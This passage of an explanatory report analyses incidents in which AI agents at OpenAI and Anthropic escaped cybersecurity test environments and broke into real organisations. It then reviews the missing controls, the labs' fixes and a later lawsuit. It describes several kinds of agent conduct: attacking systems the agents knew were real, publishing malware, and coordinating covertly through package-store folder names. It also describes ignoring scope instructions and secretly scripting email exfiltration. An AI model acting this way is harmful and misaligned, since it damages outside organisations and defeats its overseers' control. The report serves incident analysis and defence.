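The transcripts were too long to read in full, so the investigators relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to review them. The investigators found errors in the model's work, noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The messages themselves are strong evidence that the attacking agents cooperated, but the details of their motives are less certain.

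METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned repairs. For those, outsiders have mostly OpenAI's own account.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, agents had broken into real organisations' systems, affecting three organisations in all. All six runs used an environment connected with Irregular, a company that builds and helps to run such tests.

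According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models didn't have to bypass any barrier to reach the internet, and they broke into the organisations using basic techniques.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company's website had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In each run, the model eventually identified the system as real but continued the attack.

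Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early on, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

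In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped later in the run, after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic took up to three months to detect these incidents, the earliest of which took place in April. After OpenAI's disclosure led it to begin a review on 23 July, it identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed anything, so they might never have found out without the review.

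Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model failure. It points out that its models used an open path, while OpenAI's exploited an unknown flaw. Anthropic's view is a fair description of how the models reached the internet, but it is less convincing about what Opus 4.7 did after it recognised a real company's systems. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went further than was ideal, whatever the model believed.

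Only the newest model stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against relying on three incidents that differed in many other ways.

### Which controls were missing

Each case had several causes, and the laboratory should be judged differently for each cause. The classification below is partly a matter of opinion, especially for the network route at OpenAI.

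| Laboratory and failure | Relevant practice | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents share a credential | A separate identity for each agent | Known and skipped |
| OpenAI: the package service offers an indirect route out | Network isolation | Known but costly, and applied incompletely |
| OpenAI: a run continues after an alert | Monitoring and incident response | Applied, but with the wrong decision |
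| OpenAI: separate agents organise an attack together | Only general warnings about agents' behaviour | No specific control |
| Anthropic: an "offline" test is online | Checking isolation before a test | Known and skipped |
| Anthropic: nobody notices the break-ins for up to three months | Monitoring of test logs | Known and skipped |
| Anthropic: models mistake real systems for simulated ones | A clear statement of permitted targets | Omitted, though it might not have been enough |

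Anthropic's failures were more basic. Anthropic says that carefully checking every internet connection and monitoring in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Checking a connection is easy, because a tester can try to reach an outside website from the machine before the model starts. The Five Eyes guide to AI agents came out in May, after Anthropic's earliest incident, but testers could have made this check without it.

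The cooperation among OpenAI's agents comes closest to a failure that published advice had not addressed. OWASP's list includes agents that conceal their actions, and the Five Eyes guide covers the risks of connecting agents to each other, but OpenAI had not connected these agents. In July, they left messages for each other in the folder names of a package store, where a deployer who had followed the advice on messages between agents might still not have thought to look.

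Even so, the older controls would have prevented much of the harm, and OpenAI could have applied them without predicting that its agents would cooperate. Giving each agent its own package store, or read-only access to a shared one, would have stopped the agents from using the store to leave each other messages. Disconnecting the store from the internet would have stopped them from using it to reach Hugging Face.

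On 5 August, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI disclosed further escapes (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). One agent faked identities to plant malware, and another broke into a real website. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

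### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI shut down the internal model and stopped all training based on it by 25 July. It also paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

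The permanent changes address most of the causes in the table. High-risk agents must now run inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network restrictions. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment. It also added a compulsory test of its Astra model's behaviour before the model is used more widely inside the company.

A new rule about alerts may matter as much as any of these. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, whereas in June the run continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it.

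The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring uses additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. It covers all training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Before July, OpenAI would have had to commit this computing power and accept delays to its research to prevent a kind of incident it had never experienced. A competitor that chose not to monitor its models this way could have moved faster.

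OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary tests after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and harness from one of OpenAI's released products. Laboratories could often add such instructions with little effort and without spoiling a test of technical ability. But this limit still depends on agents obeying it, and the ExploitGym agents had already disregarded an instruction to use only the intended flaw.

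Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It promised to monitor test transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating incidents and check its outside vendors more rigorously. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that the company temporarily halted training and made organisational changes. Anthropic suggested that its models might never have used the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems they could attack.

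### What came out in the autumn

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegations. The complaint names incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, among others.

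Bonta called the attack entirely foreseeable, in remarks quoted by SDP Noticias' *California demanda a OpenAI por ciberataque de agentes de IA*. He has a good case on the unsafe environment and the ignored warnings. It would be harder to show that anyone should have expected hundreds of separate agents to divide an attack among themselves, although OpenAI's staff had seen the message board by late May. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

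The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had introduced the new protections, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. If the account is accurate, OpenAI had greatly improved its detection but still took too long to stop an agent. It had said in August that it was working on software to end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert.

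On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient after its context was reset, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist prompt injection. If so, deployers who rely on such training will also need to restrict where an agent can send mail, even when no attacker has written to it.
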